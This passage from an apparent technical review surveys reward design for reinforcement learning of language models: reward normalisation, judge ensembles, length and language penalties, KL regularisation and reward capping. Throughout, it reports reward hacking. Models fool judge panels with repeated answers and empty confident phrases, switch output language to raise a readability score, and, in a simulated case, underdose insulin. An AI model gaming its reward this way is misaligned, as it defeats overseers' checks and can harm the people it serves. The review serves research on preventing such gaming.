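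When Liu and colleagues added the rewards without dividing by any standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the difference in scale is probably part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards and mostly succeeds. GRPO may do better because it magnifies the remaining differences in format when all the responses in a group are equally correct.

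### Weights that change during training

Standardising within each group changes the effective weights as the model learns. If 8 of 16 responses meet a length limit, a reward of 1 for meeting it has a standard deviation of 0.5. If 15 of 16 meet it, the standard deviation falls to 0.24, so the effective weight on length roughly doubles when the model has almost mastered the rule. Nothing in the linear theory justifies this increase if meeting the limit is worth as much as before.

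To test whether this continual adjustment matters, Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and spread of each reward once, on older translation data, and kept the scale fixed throughout training. The results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO, and the model did not exploit either reward, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible scale at the start. But a fixed scale requires suitable data, because the spread of the rewards differed between sets of translations.

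Neither paper tests a deliberate schedule, such as rewarding accuracy first and brevity later. The training curves in *GDPO* suggest that the order could matter. Models learned to meet a length limit within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Accuracy began to recover only after that. The linear theory describes an agent's final behavior but not the order in which he learns it.

### Do several judges prevent reward hacking?

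Averaging judges is the AI equivalent of adding copies of a measure, and the linear theory predicts that it removes only the errors that the judges do not share. Consistent with this, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members make some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before being trained as reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a similar finding about ensembles that need less computation, which work better when the members have separately adapted layers than when they share everything except a final linear layer.

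In a more recent experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics. A judge model read each solution without access to the true answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

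Using the model itself as the judge, so that the judge changed during training, gave much the same accuracy as using a frozen copy. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the logarithms of the scores from four judges from different model families, so a firm rejection by any one judge would have lowered the reward a great deal. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed because the judges shared a bias toward confident writing and the model found wrong solutions that most of them accepted.

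Showing the judge the true answer on 1 percent of the prompts largely prevented the collapse. In the linear theory, these checks are a measure with a different fault, and a simple example shows how so few checks could be enough. Suppose the judge gives honest solutions a 95 percent chance of being correct and persuasive wrong ones 99.9 percent. Switching to persuasion then raises the reward, which is the logarithm of that probability, by about 0.05. If a judge who sees the true answer gives a wrong solution one chance in a million, the reward is −13.8, so checking one prompt in a hundred lowers the average reward by about 0.14, more than persuasion gains. Rentschler and Roberts suggest instead that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

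### How many judges is a panel worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on shared error. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between them is ρ, the panel reduces error as much as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like a mistake shared by all the others.

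Some designers lower the reward when judges disagree, as Thomas Coste and colleagues did in one of their early ensembles. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. The designer needs outside evidence of quality, and may need a lot. When Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the error in a real task, 80 pairs of answers gave no useful limit, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

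Suppose a designer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judges. If the error in that average is normally distributed with variance v, the chosen response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With one judge and 32 responses, this limit is 2.6 standard deviations of the judge's error. With four judges that together are only as accurate as 1.5 independent ones, it falls to 2.15, about the same reduction as keeping one judge and drawing 10 responses instead of 32.

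In a test on 120 mathematics problems, a very weak model wrote 32 answers to each problem. At least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. Selecting an answer by the average of five judges' scores gave a correct one for only 10 percent of the 120. Using a single judge instead did 2.8 percentage points worse on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

None of the methods Afrin and Shihab tried for combining the five scores clearly beat the plain average. They tried taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the scores based on the correlations between their errors. Each method picked just one more correct answer than the average did. In theory, unequal weights should do better when judges differ in quality, but the designer has to estimate those weights. With so few correct answers, this test could hardly have detected a modest improvement.

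### Penalties that help and penalties that harm

If a judge rewards a feature that is worth nothing, the linear theory recommends a separate penalty on that feature. Ichihara and colleagues tested such a correction on translation into Chinese, where the Llama model had learned to write in other languages to raise its readability score. GRPO had increased the share of non-Chinese outputs from 15 to 69 percent. They changed the readability reward so that any output in the wrong language got a very bad score, and the share fell to 1 percent. The next table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's:

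| | No language penalty | Language penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards added directly (GRPO) | 33% | 72% |
| Each reward standardised (MO-GRPO) | 72% | 74% |

Either remedy alone gives almost all of the benefit. The penalty removes the exploit directly, while standardising gives more weight to the accuracy reward, on which an untranslated sentence scores badly. The penalty is simpler to understand, but the designer has to notice the exploit first.

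Penalizing length is riskier, because long answers are sometimes better. Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, are below, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
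|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% (92%) | 23.1% (11%) | 29.4% (7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (86%) | 50.2% (2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71%) | 54.6% (3%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion, length reward only for correct answers | 55.4% (86%) | 53.3% (29%) | 57.7% (12%) |

In the first three rows, every model became less accurate, though one only slightly. Accuracy rose on most of the easier tests, so the same limit could be harmless for some problems and damaging for others. The table has no run trained on correctness alone, which would best isolate the effect of the length reward. AIME also has few problems, so a difference of a point or two means little.

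Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by giving length less weight. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of AIME answers over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. The linear model predicts a more gradual change, because in it every cut in the weight changes the agent's choice. But an answer either meets the limit or doesn't, so the best choice can flip suddenly as the weight falls.

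Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20 percent of the time with a long answer and 5 percent of the time with a short one. If it earns 1 for a correct answer and w for a short one, the short answer pays better whenever w is above 0.15. For an easier problem, with chances of 80 and 50 percent, the switch comes at 0.3. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 therefore changes neither choice, while lowering it to 0.25 changes only the second. (This leaves out standardising, which would shift the exact figures.)

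Giving the length reward only when the answer is correct worked better, as the last row of the table shows. With this rule, GDPO produced the only AIME result above the untrained model's. In the same example, a short answer now earns more reward only if w is above 3 for the hard problem or above 0.6 for the easier one. Weights between 0.25 and 1 can then steer the model, and Liu and colleagues found that it responded more predictably to changes in the weight.

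The conditional reward acts as a constraint that gives correctness priority, and no weighted sum can reproduce it. If a short wrong answer is worth no more than a long wrong one, any fixed bonus for brevity gives short wrong answers too much reward. This is consistent with the earlier advice to reward each response with the average true value of responses that have the same scores.

Adding a reward can also reduce performance on the original goal. In programming tasks, Liu and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for passing tests and, when all the tests passed, for being brief. They then added a reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 13 to 2.5 percent on one set of problems and from 36 to 28 percent on another, but the share of tests passed was slightly lower on all four sets. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose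 on three of the four, so the added reward does not always lower it. But a program can run without errors and still print the wrong answer, so the added reward partly encourages work that the designer may not value.

### How hard should training push?

In the exploit example, true value rose and then fell as the penalty weakened. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in language models by training on one reward model, the proxy, and using a larger one as a stand-in for true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that a larger proxy and more training data both reduced the problem in the 2022 experiments. The collapse Rentschler and Roberts observed follows the same pattern and is stronger evidence in one respect, because they counted correct answers instead of using a stand-in.

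Laidlaw and colleagues tested their correlation-based account of reward hacking in several simulated settings. In all of them, the proxy correlated with true reward under the starting behaviour, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Setting | Starting behaviour | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
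|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

The two penalties differ most in the glucose setting, where the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A system that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the original system, so a penalty on its actions stays small. But the small changes add up, and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range. A penalty on how often the system reaches each situation becomes large when this happens. Small changes don't build up this way for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, and the choice of penalty made little difference there.

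According to the theory behind the experiment, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the starting correlation. That is about 0.3 standard deviations of the proxy at a correlation of 0.95, and 0.8 at 0.6. As in the linear model, a less reliable measure should have less influence. But the experimental conditions were more favorable than real training, because the table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real designer can't observe the true reward. The penalty also mostly prevents harm rather than improving results. In the pandemic setting, the penalty on situations and actions produced only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

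Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the chatbot's "true" reward. They did not train the chatbot on it, because they found that with enough training the chatbot could exploit it too. The large model was only a better proxy, so studies that use one as a stand-in for the true reward may miss errors that it shares with the reward model used in training.

### Capping and reshaping a reward

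A designer can also cap the reward for any one response. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which rewards between 0 and a maximum B lead to the best responses when β, the strength of the KL penalty, is fixed. They find that each response should receive B if its value is above a threshold and 0 if it is below.

This is because slightly raising the reward for one response makes it more common after training and all the others proportionally rarer. Average value rises if that response is better than the current average and falls if it is worse. The designer should therefore give the maximum reward to every response above the average and zero to every response below it. The threshold is the average value that the model reaches under this scheme, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

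For example, take three responses that are equally common at the start, with values of 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1 and B = 2. If the designer uses the true values as rewards, the average value is 1.58. If she gives 2 to the best response and 0 to the others, the average is 1.68.

This looks like a bonus for reaching a target, and it conflicts with the advice to reward true value itself. The two answers differ because they treat the penalty differently. If leaving the starting behaviour really harms the designer, her objective matches the model's when the reward equals true value, and no other reward does better. Wang and colleagues do not count it as a harm and only limit it through B. This matters in their motivating example, in which a user prefers a neutral answer to a slanted one. Tripling the difference between the two rewards raises average value from 1.23 to 1.69, but cutting β to a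 third would have the same effect.

Their experiments steer a finished model while it writes and do not train it. They use a smooth version of the threshold. The table gives average scores for one model on questions from the website Reddit, with two methods of steering, reward-guided search and controlled decoding:

| Reward used | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
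| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Original reward with a cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Threshold at the average of the untrained model's responses | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Threshold by Wang and colleagues' rule | 3.40 | 3.37 |

A plain cap helped slightly with one method and hurt with the other. It stops the highest scores from dominating, but it treats good and excellent responses alike. In the exploit example, a cap worked very well because no honest response was worth more than the cap.

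The scores in the table come from the same reward model that guided the writing, so they can't rule out reward hacking. Wang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to compare responses, and it rated theirs as good as or better than those from the original reward in 59 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the setting. These figures are hard to interpret because they count ties as successes. If two equally good methods tied 20 percent of the time, each would score 60 percent. The 59 percent result could therefore mean there was no improvement, although 75 percent suggests a real one.
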